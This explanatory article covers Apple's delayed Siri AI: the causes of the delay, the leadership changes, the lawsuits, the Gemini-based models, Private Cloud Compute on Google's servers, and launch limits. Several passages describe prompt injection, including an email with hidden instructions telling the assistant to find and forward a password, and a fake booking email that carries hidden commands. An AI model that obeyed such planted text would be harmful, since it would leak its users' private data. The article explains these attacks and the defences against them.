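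Federighi gave the technical explanation to TechRadar and Tom's Guide in June 2025. Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri's architecture. It had the first working before the 2024 conference and was confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers spent months improving it, but its design kept them from reaching the quality Apple wanted. They gave up on it in early 2025 and moved to the second version.

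At a staff meeting that August, he said the first version was a hybrid, according to Bloomberg. It kept the old Siri for existing commands, such as setting a timer, and added a separate system based on language models for the new requests. The second version replaced the whole assistant with a single system.

A hybrid would struggle because some part of it must first decide which system should handle a request, and people don't word their requests to fit one system or the other. The old Siri could set an ordinary reminder, but "Remind me to leave when Mom's flight lands" also involves a question about personal data, which it couldn't answer. The two systems would have to pass information back and forth, and each exchange could introduce a mistake.

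But architecture can't fully explain the delay. Siri AI runs on models based on Google's Gemini, so Apple evidently also needed a better model. Federighi did not mention using Gemini in June 2025, and Apple may not yet have decided to.

### How small errors add up

A week after the delay, Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told his staff that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg's account, quoted in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025).

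That sounds dreadful, but an assistant can be that unreliable even when each of its parts is quite good. To answer the question about the flight, the software has to do roughly this:

1. Recognise that the question needs both personal data and a live flight lookup.
2. Work out which contact is "Mom".
3. Find the messages or emails about her flight.
4. Pick the right flight, not her return journey or last year's trip.
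5. Read the flight number and date correctly.
6. Look up the flight and report the arrival time.

Suppose that each step succeeds 95% of the time and that mistakes at one step are independent of mistakes at the others. The chance that all six succeed is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

So the user gets a wrong answer, or none, more than one time in four.

| Steps | All succeed, at 95% each | All succeed, at 99% each |
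|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 8 | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

Four to eight steps that each succeed 95% of the time would produce roughly Walker's range. He gave no breakdown, so this doesn't prove that Apple's software failed this way. The table also treats mistakes as independent, which real ones aren't. If they cluster on the same few confusing requests, more requests succeed from start to finish than the table shows. A later step can also catch an earlier error, for example when no flight has the number that the software read.

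The table helps explain why months of work might not have been enough. To get a six-step request right 95% of the time, Apple would have needed to cut errors at each step from one in 20 to fewer than one in 100. Removing steps also helps, and a single system has fewer hand-offs than a hybrid.

In *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the delay had another cause, the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one string of tokens, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's words from the rest. A stranger could send an email with instructions to find a password in the user's notes and forward it. Willison pointed out that the new Siri would combine everything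 such an attack needs: private data, the ability to act, and messages from strangers.

Apple has never given this as a reason, and Walker spoke of quality, so it remains a guess, though a good one. Attackers choose their words to make the model fail, so its success rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how it handles attacks. Ternus also still holds back agent features because of their risks.

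### Who ran Apple's AI, and what they disagreed about

John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018, ran Siri and the teams that built its models when Apple made the promise. In January 2025 Apple sent in Kim Vorrath, a 36-year veteran known for rescuing troubled projects, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in iDrop News' *Apple’s Head of Siri Remains Positive Despite ‘Ugly’ and Embarrassing Delays*. Two weeks after Apple announced the delay, Bloomberg reported that Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. Cook put Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri, and Rockwell now reported to Federighi.

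Then people began to leave. Ruoming Pang, who led the team of about 100 that built Apple's models, went to Meta in July 2025 for a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million. Walker left that autumn, and so did Ke Yang, weeks after taking charge of a team working on web search for Siri. Apple announced on 1 December that Giannandrea would step down and retire in the spring, and it hired Amar Subramanya, an engineer from Microsoft who had spent 16 years at Google, as vice president of AI under Federighi. By the end of January 2026, Bloomberg had reported that several more researchers had left, along with Stuart Bowers, a senior Siri executive who went to Google DeepMind.

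Nearly all of these departures came after March 2025, so they can't have caused the first delay. They may well have contributed to the second, in early 2026.

Older disputes are more likely causes of the delay. The Information reported in April 2025 that Giannandrea's group had repeatedly changed its mind about whether to build a small model for the phone and a large one for servers, or a single large one. According to the same report, managers told engineers in 2023 that they could compare their work with other companies' models but not put those models into finished Apple products. The New York Times reported that Cook had approved a bigger budget for AI chips that year, but that Luca Maestri, then the chief financial officer, cut the increase by more than half.

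The argument over whether to build or buy AI continued after the delay. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Apple was considering models from Anthropic and OpenAI for Siri, which demoralised the people building Apple's own models. That August, The Information reported that Eddy Cue, the head of services, wanted Apple to buy an AI company such as Mistral or Perplexity, while Federighi was reluctant. Apple settled the question for Siri in January 2026 by turning to Google.

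Almost all of this comes from unnamed employees, and any who lost an argument have a motive to blame those who won it. But the reports agree that Apple spent 2023 and 2024 undecided about which models to use. Apple's own published test scores, which trailed GPT-4o's, are consistent with that.

### Lawsuits and regulators

The delay led to two sets of lawsuits and an advertising watchdog's finding in the United States, and to a regulator's case in South Korea.

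| Case | Brought by | Status in early December 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability claims | National Advertising Division | Closed in April 2025 | None |
| *Landsheft v. Apple* | iPhone buyers in the US | Settled, awaiting final approval on 24 February 2027 | $250 million |
| *Tucker v. Apple* and a related suit | Shareholders | Apple's request for dismissal fully argued on paper, with no ruling known | None so far |
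| iPhone 16 advertising | Korea Fair Trade Commission | Examiners have recommended penalties, and Apple is preparing its defence | Up to 67 billion won ($50 million) |

The National Advertising Division, part of a self-regulatory body for American business, can only make recommendations. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), Apple's website listed its AI features under the heading "Available Now" when the iPhone 16 came out, although Apple released many of them between October 2024 and March 2025. The heading also covered personal context, onscreen awareness and actions across apps. Apple disclosed the features' actual availability in footnotes and small print, which the division considered too hard to find. The division did not rule on the Ramsey video because Apple had already permanently withdrawn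 it. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released but agreed to follow the recommendations.

Peter Landsheft filed the first consumer suit in March 2025, and seven related ones followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The buyers argued that Apple had advertised abilities that did not exist, partly to reverse falling iPhone sales. Apple agreed to settle in December 2025, and the terms became public the following May. The settlement covers people in the US who bought an iPhone 16, 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Apple admits no wrongdoing and says the dispute concerns "the availability of two additional features", which were the main subject of an advertising campaign.

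Each buyer who files a claim by 21 December 2026 should get at least $25 per phone and at most $95. Lawyers told the court in November that the figure would probably be $61 or more, as MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) notes. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the number of phones at roughly 37 million. If every owner claimed, the fund would come to less than $7 each:

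$250 million ÷ 37 million = $6.76

At $61 per phone, the settlement can cover at most about 4.1 million phones before legal fees, so the lawyers must expect claims for no more than one in nine eligible phones.

Five of the named plaintiffs objected that the settlement gives the same treatment to claims of very different value. The judge rejected the objection in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), reasoning that the missing Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. That is true of the features, but someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in June 2024 had not yet seen the iPhone 16 advertisements.

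The shareholders have a harder case to prove because US securities law requires them to show that Apple's statements were false and that executives knew this or were reckless about it. Their suit also covers Apple's conduct in a dispute over App Store commissions. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*, Apple's main argument is that nothing proves it knew in June 2024 that the two Siri features would take longer than expected.

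In South Korea, a complaint by the consumer group Seoul YMCA in March 2025 led the Fair Trade Commission to examine nine advertised features. Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *Irreführende KI-Werbung beim iPhone 16* that the commission's examiners concluded Apple had failed to deliver four of them as promised: custom emoji, an image generator, step-by-step help from Siri, and personal context. According to Lee (2026) in *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads*, the law allows a fine of up to 2% of related sales, and the commission estimates those sales at 3.35 trillion won. Apple received the examiners' report on 24 November and has six weeks to respond. In a statement that Sellers (2026) reprints in *Apple faces a South Korean probe over allegedly iPhone 16 advertising*, Apple rejects the conclusions and points to the dozens of other features it has released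 in Korean.

### High standards or vaporware

Apple says it held the new Siri back because it was not good enough. Walker told his staff that competitors might have released the features "in this state or worse". The evidence supports him. An assistant that fails a fifth to a third of the time is not ready for hundreds of millions of people, and Apple accepted public embarrassment, and later a large settlement, rather than release a poor version and call it a beta.

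John Gruber made the opposite case in March 2025, in an essay called "Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino". In a passage quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business, he calls the new Siri vaporware, the industry's word for products that a company announces but does not have. Willison (2025) summarises Gruber's finding that Apple had released every feature it had demonstrated to journalists and none of those it had shown only in videos. Apple's staff had not shown the new Siri to reporters even with a prepared script and phone.

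Joswiak's reply that the software was really running doesn't show that it was reliable enough for customers, who get only one attempt. At Walker's success rates, which describe the software after nine more months of work, the chance of getting three requests right in a row would be between 30% (0.667³) and 51% (0.8³). A film crew would therefore need two to four attempts on average to record the flight, the lunch and the drive without a mistake. The recording could be genuine even if the software was "a barely working prototype", a description from Bloomberg that BGR's *Apple's Top Siri Exec Calls AI Crisis 'Ugly' And 'Embarrassing'* repeats.

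The two readings mostly concern different decisions. Apple was right not to release the software in March 2025, but it was wrong to advertise it in September 2024, when Apple had no version it would let a reporter watch. High standards would have applied to the advertisement too. Walker himself told his staff that promoting the features early had made matters worse.

It is harder to say whether Apple knowingly deceived people. Federighi's claim that he expected to finish by spring is plausible, since engineers often underestimate how long the last part of a project takes. The Korean case makes it harder to believe, because in February 2025, at most five weeks before announcing the delay, Apple was still advertising personal context for early April. Executives could have been hiding what they knew, or nobody had told the people who wrote the website. Internal messages would probably show which,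 but the consumer claims were settled, so no trial of them will make those messages public. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* points instead to the shareholder suit, where Apple would have to start handing over such documents if the judge lets the case proceed.

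## How Gemini came to power Siri, and what that means for privacy

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration, which ended Apple's long argument over whether to build or buy the models behind Siri. In a joint statement on Google's blog (Google, 2026), the companies wrote that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power a more personalised Siri that year. Apple had decided that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute" (PCC).

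In January, Private Cloud Compute (PCC) ran only on Apple's own servers, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Google's machines would never handle a Siri request. The only hint otherwise was the phrase "cloud technology". Five months later, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. The January sentence stayed true only because Apple had changed what PCC included.

The companies also left out the price, the length of the contract and which Gemini models Apple would use. When analysts asked later that month, Tim Cook said, "we will not release any details", according to heise online's *After Gemini-Siri Deal*. Google executives called their company Apple's "preferred cloud provider" but did not answer an analyst's question about the deal.

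The two best-known numbers come from the press, and Apple has confirmed neither. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeats its earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That would be roughly 2% of Apple's research and development budget, and much less than Google and Microsoft are investing in AI. The Next Web puts the model behind the new Siri at 1.2 trillion parameters. A model of that size has to run in a data centre.

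Apple had reportedly also considered OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *What Apple and Google’s Gemini deal means for both companies*. Unlike them, Google could offer its own data centres and AI chips as well as a frontier model. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) notes that Apple had trained models on Google's chips since 2024, and argues that it is simpler to run the models where Apple and Google built them. This is a weak reason, because a finished model is a file that Apple can copy anywhere, and Apple runs most of the new models on its own hardware.

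### The five models and where they run

Apple announced the new models on 8 June 2026. In its technical account, Apple describes five of them but gives sizes only for the two that run on devices. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model, and ADM stands for Apple Diffusion Model, which makes images.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Phone, tablet or computer | Text and understanding images |
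| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Apple's most capable devices | Dictation, expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | PCC, on Apple's chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | PCC, on Apple's chips | Generating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | PCC, on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning, tasks that use several tools |

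AFM 3 Core Advanced matters for privacy because it lets a phone do work that would otherwise need a server. Apple has not published how many bits each of its 20 billion parameters uses. At two bits each, as in Apple's 2025 model, they would need 5 gigabytes, which is too much of a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps them in the phone's larger but slower storage. When a request arrives, a small part of the model selects the groups of parameters that suit the request, and the phone copies only those into working memory. At two bits each, 4 billion active parameters would need 1 gigabyte.

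Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, but they select a new set for every token. A phone can't copy parameters out of storage that fast, so Apple's model selects one set for the request and revises it only occasionally while writing the answer.

Apple's own graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 23.3%. They favored AFM 3 Cloud over its predecessor by a wider margin, 64.7% to 8.7%. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud Pro was only about 10% higher than with AFM 3 Cloud on text, and 14% higher on images.

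By this measure, most of the improvement came from models that run on Apple's own servers, and the move into Google's data centres added fairly little. But the graders scored general prompts. Apple built the Pro model for long, multi-step tasks, where small gains in accuracy add up, and it published no score for those tasks.

### How Apple used Gemini

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told journalists that Apple had trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). This is usually called distillation. A large model answers many questions, and engineers train a smaller model to produce similar answers. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability without copying its parameters.

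That sounds like a smaller role for Gemini than January's wording, "based on Google's Gemini models". In its technical account, Apple adds that all five models "shared a common initial foundation", but doesn't say who built it. If it was a Gemini model, Apple's models descend directly from Google's. If Apple trained it from scratch, Gemini may only have helped train them. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five as distilled from unspecified Gemini models, while The Next Web describes the largest as a custom model built on Gemini technology. Subramanya's remark does not settle Gemini's role in the Pro model, because it covered only the other four.

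The answer matters for how much Apple depends on Google, but very little for privacy. A finished model is a long list of numbers. Only the software around it could send data back to the company that trained it, and Apple controls that software. Users' privacy depends on which computer runs the model and who can access that computer.

Craig Federighi mostly answered the first concern. He told the same journalists that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none", and that Apple doesn't use the models Google offers its customers, any Google code on the phone, or Google Search as its source of knowledge. These statements don't rule out Google's machines processing a user's email.

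### Which requests leave the phone

Software called the System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request based on the request's complexity and how much personal context it needs. Federighi called it "key to the privacy architecture of our entire system". But Subramanya said the goal was to pick "the model that provides the best response at the lowest latency", or shortest delay (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). Those aims can conflict. If a server gives a slightly better answer than the phone, Subramanya's rule favours the server, while Ternus told the September audience that Apple Intelligence runs on the device whenever it can.

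Apple gives only examples of how this works in practice. In its privacy statement of 14 September, Apple says that an on-device model decides which notifications deserve priority, and that Image Playground sends the user's description of an image to PCC. In 2025, Dittmar and colleagues found that Macs generated these images themselves. The images may well be better now, but the descriptions no longer stay on the device.

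Apple has not published a list of Siri requests that go to Google's data centres. The closest it has come is to describe the Pro model's work as complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", meaning tasks in which the model uses apps and other software.

### One request about a flight

Suppose a user tells Siri, "Find my flight on Friday and text Anna when I land." Apple has not described the whole path of such a request, but its descriptions of the separate parts fit together roughly as follows.

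1. *The phone turns the speech into text.* On recent iPhones a model on the device does this, so no recording leaves it. Where a device can't, the audio goes to Apple, and Siri may also send contacts and the user's location, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, in a version from before Siri AI came out. Apple could then listen, and only its promise not to store the audio without permission protects the user. The Siri settings screen shows which arrangement applies.

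2. *The phone looks for the booking.* It searches the Spotlight Semantic Index, which organises the phone's contents by meaning, so that "flight" can turn up an email headed "Your trip to Lisbon". No data moves. Spyware or someone with the passcode could read the email, as they could without Siri.

3. *The System Orchestrator picks a model.* If an on-device model can do the job, the email stays on the phone. Otherwise the phone encrypts the request together with the relevant part of the email and sends it through PCC's outside relay, whose operator can't read the email. Apple says it designed the system to pick out only the data that the model needs, so the server should receive one booking and not the whole mailbox.

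4. *A server decrypts the request and runs the model.* The booking is now readable inside the server, and this is where the owner of the machine matters most. On Apple's servers, Apple is the company best placed to spy, though the lack of remote login tools and the public log of software make that hard. This request uses several tools, so it might go to the Pro model. In that case the machine belongs to Google, and chips from Intel and NVIDIA keep its memory encrypted.

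5. *Something has to look up the actual landing time.* The email contains only the scheduled one. Apple handles questions about current events through its own World Knowledge Service, so the flight number and date probably go there. A flight number on its own narrows the user down to a planeload of people. Apple's privacy statement refers readers to a separate policy for these searches, so PCC's guarantees may not cover them. For some lookups Apple uses private information retrieval, which fetches an entry from a database without revealing to the server which one it was. Its example is suggested images and emoji.

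6. *The answer returns to the phone, encrypted, and the server deletes the request.* Apple may keep the approximate size of the request and the answer, the features involved and the time taken. It says it does not link these to the user's account.

7. *The phone sends the message to Anna.* If it goes by iMessage, Apple delivers it but can't read it. If it goes as an ordinary text message, the phone companies can. In 2025 Magid found that the old Siri sent Apple the text of dictated messages even when it had no need to, and somebody should repeat that test on Siri AI.

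A user can check whether the booking left the phone by exporting an Apple Intelligence Report, which lists requests to PCC and to outside services such as ChatGPT, but the user has to turn on logging first.

Encryption does not prevent prompt injection. If the email were a fake booking with hidden instructions, it would stay private on every server, but the model could still follow those instructions. In *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, Apple engineers said they limit what a model may do and treat outside content as data, not instructions. The limits are more dependable, since models still confuse data with instructions.

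### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

The company that runs a data centre can normally read anything in its computers' memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of one isolated program with a key that the rest of the machine can't use. The data centre's staff can still start or stop the program, but anything they copy from its memory is scrambled. Like Apple's own servers, the processor also signs a record of the protected software so that phones can check it.

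PCC in Google's data centres uses Intel's version of this for the main processor and NVIDIA's for the chips that run the model. A Google chip called Titan checks that the machine has started with the right software. Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the layer beneath the sealed-off program, so that outsiders can inspect it, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, a 2026 account of the project by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla.

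Apple says that all five of its original requirements still apply. They do not all carry over equally well.

| Requirement | What Apple keeps | What is different on Google's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses data only for the request and then deletes it | Nothing announced |
| Enforceable guarantees | Phones accept only software that Apple has approved | The guarantees also depend on chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
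| No privileged runtime access | The ban covers all the software on the machine, down to the firmware | Google's staff have physical access to the machines |
| Non-targetability | Outside relays and anonymous tokens hide who is asking | Nothing announced |
| Verifiable transparency | Apple promises to publish all the software | Researchers depend on Apple for access to live machines |

The second row shows the biggest change. In 2024 Apple wanted guarantees that did not rely on outside components, and it could meet that standard because it designed its own chips. It now relies on three other companies having designed their chips properly.

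Apple tries to make up for this by requiring two separate proofs. For any component that could leak personal data, at least two independent companies' chips must vouch for the software. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance each year of learning to forge one company's proof. If the two are independent, the chance of forging both is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500. Real failures may not be independent, though. Someone who can tamper with a machine in person can attack both chips in it, and Intel, NVIDIA, Google and Apple all have to obey American courts. The rule is a very good defence against a flaw in one company's product and a weaker one against a government.

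Apple also keeps its own permanent record of every Google machine that PCC uses, so that nobody can add or swap one unnoticed. This suggests that Apple does not simply take Google's word for which machines are in use. Apple still has to trust Google to some extent, though it has clearly tried to limit how much. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud".

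Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a scale for cloud AI at a conference in June. Level 0 is an ordinary service that relies on policies. Level 1 adds software that auditors can check, and Level 2 adds public verification and protection against singling out one user. Level 3 covers hardware tampering and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Krstić said that Apple had not lowered its requirements for Google's data centres. The scale is a sensible way to compare services, but Apple both wrote it and used it to rate its own service.

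### What critics object to

Security specialists mostly object to confidential computing itself. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog on security engineering, argues that the technology's list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking signed software records do not work at scale. Its author still believes in the technology and praises PCC for taking it further than others have. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes the related point that secure hardware changes who has to be trusted but does not remove the need for trust.

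Apple seems to agree with much of this. It says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, and it has added other barriers. An isolated process handles incoming network data first, the server regularly replaces the software that different requests share, and a separate sealed-off program holds the encryption keys. An attacker who broke through Intel's protection would still have to get past these barriers.

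flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* is much more hostile. The blog points out that the Secure Enclave, Apple's own security chip, is missing from the Google machines, and that Apple still offers no reproducible builds. It also cites an audit by Trail of Bits of a private AI system for WhatsApp, which found eight serious flaws that let a server pass its checks when the record of its software was incomplete.

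The complaint about reproducible builds is right, but it also applied to PCC on Apple's servers. The WhatsApp audit is a good reason to examine Apple's system for the same mistakes, but it isn't evidence that Apple made them, because Meta built the WhatsApp system.

A more immediate problem is that little outside evidence covers the Google machines. Dittmar and colleagues tested PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026, and the Ernst & Young audit that Apple (2026) posted covers the year to 30 April. Both periods ended before Apple announced the expansion in June, so everything reassuring that outsiders have found about PCC concerns the version on Apple's own hardware.

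In June Apple promised to publish all the software for the Google version, release research tools, give researchers access to live machines through its bounty programme and update its security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks company policy changes, dates a large revision of the guide to 7 July. None of the topics it lists from the revised guide mentions Google Cloud.

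The revised guide does describe two other changes that matter for the flight request. A "Multi-Turn Agent" carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next, so that Siri can remember the flight when the user asks "which terminal?" This means "stateless" can no longer mean that the server starts afresh with every question in a conversation. PCC servers can also check other servers on the phone's behalf, so the phone no longer has to check every machine that handles the data. Both changes make sense for an assistant that performs several steps, and they give researchers more to examine.

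Apple admitted in June that PCC on Google Cloud was still "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. People who tested Siri AI during those months may therefore have had weaker protection than Apple described. Apple did not say which protections were missing.

### What Google can learn

If the design works, Google receives money and encrypted data. It also inevitably learns how many machines Apple uses, how much traffic reaches them and when. It does not receive the user's name or the phone's internet address. It can't read the booking or Anna's name, so it can't train Gemini on them or use them to sell advertising.

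Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what happens when a government demands user data from Google instead of Apple. Google could hand over only what it has, and encrypted memory is of little use without the key. A court could try to make Google do more, such as alter a machine, but phones would reject any altered software that Apple had not approved. A secret attack on the hardware remains possible, and Google's staff are best placed to carry one out. So Sandhu's worry is legitimate, although a government would probably find it easier to go after the user's phone.

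Sandhu also called the arrangement "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". That is probably true, and Ternus more or less conceded the dependency when he told TIME that Apple builds only the parts where it can make a real difference. The description explains why Apple went to Google, but not whether the engineering works.

Apple's engineers told developers that PCC's guarantees do not apply when an app sends data directly to a model from Google or Anthropic. That company's policy then governs the data, so two apps on the same phone could both use Gemini with very different privacy protections.

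9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reports that Apple now asks permission before some features send data to Google Cloud, such as when someone generates a shape in Apple's office apps. It is unclear whether those features use PCC. Apple evidently thinks people may care that Google's computers are involved, but its September privacy statement for Apple Intelligence doesn't mention Google, so someone reading it would not learn that the flight booking might go to a Google data centre.

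### What the iPhone knows and what Apple knows

Federighi defends this design mainly by distinguishing "between what your iPhone knows and what, say, Apple as a company knows", a distinction he thinks many people find hard to grasp. In an interview after the June conference, he said that the user's data "stays on your phone" and that Siri uses it on the user's behalf, while "Apple doesn't get to know any of this stuff" (MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi*).

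People who find it creepy that Siri can find their flight often assume that someone at Apple could find it too, but that is wrong for anything an on-device model does. This distinction between Siri's access and Apple's explains how Ternus can present access to a person's whole life as an advantage without contradicting the privacy claim.

But it omits the server. When the flight request goes to PCC, the booking leaves the phone. More accurately, the phone holds the mailbox, a server briefly holds one email, and no company can read that email as long as the protections work. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* rightly describes such systems as much weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which no server can read the message.

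Federighi made an even stronger claim to reporters at the conference, telling them that requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". Apple had designed the system to work that way, but the flaw in PCC that became public three weeks earlier had shown that it could fail.

Apple also collects some data with users' permission. When people agree to share analytics, it collects general trends, including trends in what Apple Intelligence processes, using methods meant to hide individuals' identities. In October MacRumors found text for a new setting in a test version of the Apple TV software. The setting would let users help improve Apple's foundation models by allowing the company to "collect and use your text and audio interactions with Siri".

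Apple can reasonably ask users to share data, as it has done for Siri recordings since 2019. But in June it wrote, without listing any exceptions, that it does not use "user interactions" to train its foundation models. People who turn on the setting will give Apple the kind of data that Federighi said it doesn't get to know.

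## Siri AI on release: limits, languages and test results

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026 as a beta that worked only in English. iPhone owners in the European Union and China did not get it. Apple had also prepared a waitlist and announced limits on how much people could use the assistant. By early December, Apple had added five languages, but both regional restrictions remained.

| | On release, 14 September | Early December |
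|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish |
| iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the EU | Not available | Not available |
| Mac and Vision Pro in the EU | Available | Available |
| Mainland China | No Apple Intelligence | A first set of Apple Intelligence features due in December, without Siri AI |

The new languages came with the 27.2 software updates on 26 October. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a notice in which Apple promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. German is not among the new or promised languages, as Nicolas (2026) complained from Germany in *Siri AI*. A German speaker in Zurich, which is outside the EU, should therefore be able to use Siri AI on an iPhone, but only in another language.

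### The waitlist and the usage limits

Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or later, or an iPad or Mac with at least Apple's M1 chip, according to eWeek's *Apple’s AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27*. People who installed a test version on those devices over the summer still had to join a waitlist. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) put the wait at up to a week, while 9to5Mac found that many people reported waiting one to two weeks.

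In the seventh beta, Apple added code to show each person an estimated wait, which it could adjust from its servers as demand changed. Both sites concluded that the public would have to queue too. 9to5Mac's explanation, that Apple wanted to see how much server capacity the assistant needed, is plausible. Apple does not seem to have published how long people waited after the release.

On the day of Ternus's September keynote, *Apple's Fine Print* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that Siri AI would have a daily limit and that Apple would charge for use beyond it. On its support page, Apple says only that limits will come "in the future", to keep the service reliable for everyone. They will vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on Apple's servers. Users who reach a limit will have to wait, but Apple doesn't say how long.

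Most iCloud+ plans will include a larger allowance, 9to5Mac reported from the event. Apple's support page lists numbers only for summaries of home security camera video, which cover one camera on the 2-terabyte plan, two on the 6-terabyte plan and five on the 12-terabyte plan. It doesn't list how many Siri AI questions a day are free or how many more a subscription would buy.

### The dispute with the European Union

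Apple blames the European restriction on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors. Under Article 6(7), these companies must give others access to the same operating system features that their own services use. If Siri AI can read messages and act inside apps on an iPhone, Apple has to let rival assistants do the same.

According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), regulators interpret the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) as requiring Apple to give any assistant nearly unlimited access as soon as Siri AI launches, without essential protections. Apple points out that security researchers have already shown how attackers could hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It offered to build a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same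 abilities as Siri AI. Apple proposed launching Siri AI at once and introducing the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission, which enforces the law, refused.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products (AJC (2026)). He also gave a very different account of the 18-month plan, reported by Il Sole 24 Ore. He said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which was "not an option".

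The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* repeats the legal point that companies alone decide what to launch but must comply with the law when they do. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, noted that this was very different from what Apple had been saying since June.

The law doesn't ban Siri AI, as the Commission says, but it does forbid Apple to launch the assistant on the terms Apple wanted. The maximum fine for a first offence is 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $48 billion based on Apple's latest annual revenue. The phrase "Apple's only" therefore slightly overstates the case.

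Apple's security argument also has a weakness. By proposing the Trusted System Agent as an intermediary, Apple accepted that other assistants could have this access safely, so the dispute was about timing. Apple wanted a head start of up to 18 months. It could give up that head start by launching Siri AI and the intermediary together, but if that took 18 months from the September release, European iPhone owners would wait until March 2028 for Siri AI.

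Apple also has a commercial reason to resist, because Article 6(7) would take away much of the advantage that Ternus sees in Siri AI's access to personal data. The Commission has also opened proceedings against Google, to make it give other AI agents the same access to Android that Gemini has.

Mac owners in the EU can use Siri AI because the Commission does not list macOS as a covered operating system. Siri AI is not available on the Apple Watch there because the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has it.

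Apple's relations with the EU have improved, with less progress towards a launch. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call on 30 June between Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, but no launch. In early October, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. Apple had accused regulators in June of refusing to engage constructively, but in its notice of 26 October it said it was "working constructively with the EU". It does not appear to have announced a launch date since.

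### China

Apple needed permission to offer any Apple Intelligence feature in China. It said in June that it was still working through regulatory requirements (IT Brief Australia). Companies there must register a generative AI service before launching it and run it on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies (Techlicious). Apple's usual models don't qualify, so it partnered with the Chinese company Alibaba.

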